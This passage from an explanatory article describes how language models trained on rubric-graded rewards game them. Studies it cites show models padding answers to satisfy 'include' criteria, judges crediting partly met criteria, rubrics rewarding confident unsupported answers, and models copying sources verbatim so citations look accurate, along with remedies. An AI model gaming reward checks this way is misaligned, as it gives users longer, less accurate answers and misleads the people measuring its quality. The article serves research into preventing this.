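Even with the better judge, training lengthened the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

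| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90 percent of the points in these rubrics were for including something and only 9 percent were for avoiding errors or unwanted material, so an extra sentence could easily gain points and would rarely lose any. Answers that met more of the "include" criteria contained more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria they met. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, although the share of false claims can also rise as texts get longer.

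The decline may be smaller than it appears, because the judges working without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics for comparison, so the study shows only a correlation between the types of criteria and the longer answers.

### Credit for partly met criteria

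Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three frontier models rejected. In 36 percent of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For example, a judge might accept "Halvorsen founded a herbarium" for a criterion that also requires the biography to say the herbarium was open to the public. Such criteria cause grading errors in ordinary testing too, but in training the model can learn that the second part is unnecessary.

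In another 35 percent of cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unexplained. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. These shares are uncertain because GPT-5.4 diagnosed the errors and a smaller model sorted them into categories. GPT-4o mini, the weaker judge, produced about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, with a similar mix of errors. Splitting compound criteria would presumably remove some of these errors for either judge.

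### Confident answers to unanswerable questions

A generated rubric can also reward a claim that nobody could support. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents gave no such number and reported no trials on preventing infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero. Under that rubric, an answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, while an answer explaining why nobody could calculate the number scored 36.

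Across 150 tasks, an unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one in 8 to 26 percent of cases, depending on which model wrote the rubric. Asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on 45 especially difficult tasks from 36 to 22 percent for Claude Opus 5 and from 67 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. On the same 45 tasks, the unsupported answer always scored lower when the rubric was based on a description of what the documents did and didn't support.

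The exact failure rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. For one set of rubrics and answers, the rate was 33 percent with one model, 67 percent with another and 76 percent with a third. Qin and colleagues also gave a strong model the rubric and had it write the unsupported answers deliberately. Their results show that the rubrics would reward such answers, but not how often a model would learn to write them during training.

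### Scores that bunch at the top

Late in Yang and colleagues' training runs, every model's average reward was between 92 and 98 percent. On the medical questions, the training rubric no longer distinguished the largest model from the much weaker smallest one. They scored 98.0 and 97.2 percent in training, but 28.2 and 16.3 percent when the stronger judge graded them on the independent test.

Bunched scores also cause problems in training. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the rewards differ slightly, the formula magnifies the differences. Rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 produce the same advantages as the rewards for the four Halvorsen biographies, which were much further apart. A single mistake by the judge could then determine which answer the training program reinforces.

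### Updating the criteria during training

One response is to add criteria as the model's answers change. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. The language model turned differences that the human-written rubric didn't cover into new criteria, about eight per question. Some of these discouraged excessive detail and long lists.

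Compared with fixed human rubrics, this raised the trained model's score from 52.4 to as much as 56.5 percent on Arena-Hard and from 36.2 to as much as 38.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled version, which adjusts for the advantage of longer answers.

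| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed human rubrics plus general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Criteria added during training (two versions) | 54.0–55.0% | 30.4–31.5% |

Adjusting for length removes the gain from fixed rubrics and reduces the new criteria's extra gain from about 8 points to about 3. The general criteria in the third row came from the earlier work on checklists, which added a requirement to answer directly without excessive information. After the adjustment, they did almost as well as the new criteria, and they require far fewer resources to use.

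*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using rubrics that changed during training. GPT-4.1 first wrote criteria based on web searches, and these criteria stayed in use throughout. As training went on, it compared the model's reports and added criteria for new strengths and penalties for new tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The program dropped any of these later criteria on which every report got the same score and kept those that separated the reports most, which directly addresses bunched scores.

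The model's average score on four tests of long answers rose from 53.9 to 65.6 percent. Each test had its own rubrics, written or checked by humans, so the gain was not limited to the training criteria. But the two scores are from before and after this whole stage of training, which also rewarded good citations and formatting, so they can't be used to work out how much the changing criteria or the penalties contributed.

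Some evidence suggests that penalties are hard to write in advance. Gunjal and colleagues found that their trained model scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench with or without penalties for expected mistakes in the generated rubrics. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes will matter. This makes it more promising to penalize tricks that have already appeared, but a direct comparison would be more convincing.

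Favouring the criteria that separate answers most could also backfire. When Yang and colleagues gave such criteria more weight in training, the stronger judge gave a score of 27.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for ordinary training. Their rubrics were fixed, so the result may not apply when new criteria keep being added. Updating rubrics automatically adds another risk, because models that revise rubrics tend to add their own preferences. Asgari and colleagues warn that if the model revising the rubric and the model being trained are from the same family, training may reward agreement with that family's preferences instead of success at the task.

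### Correcting for length

The AlpacaEval results are the clearest evidence here that a length correction can expose an inflated score. HealthBench Professional also adjusts its scores for length. These corrections apply only to the test, so a model can still learn to write longer answers unless developers also change the reward. Developers could subtract points for each extra word, but a penalty that suits a short biography might make a model leave important facts out of a long report. A criterion against unnecessary material is more flexible, but it relies on the judge to decide what is unnecessary.

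### Dropping criteria and stopping early

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step, usually 30 to 50 percent of them, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. For their largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical ones. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise "names her birthplace" could keep rewarding the same behaviour after "says where she was born" was dropped.

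Dropping criteria slows the decline but has little effect on the best score a model reaches. In the science run without this method, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 percent, well above the later average with dropped criteria, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts, which developers could combine with either dropping criteria or stopping early.

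A held-out judge, which grades the answers but does not affect the reward, can show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper signal that needs no other judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the highest score from the frontier-model judges. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when to stop.

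Both signals still depend on the rubric. If it doesn't penalize padding, a stronger judge may also approve of padding, as the frontier models did when given the rubric. So developers also need a test that doesn't use the training rubric, preferably one where people compare answers blind, as in the Meta researchers' evaluation of AI-written paper sections.
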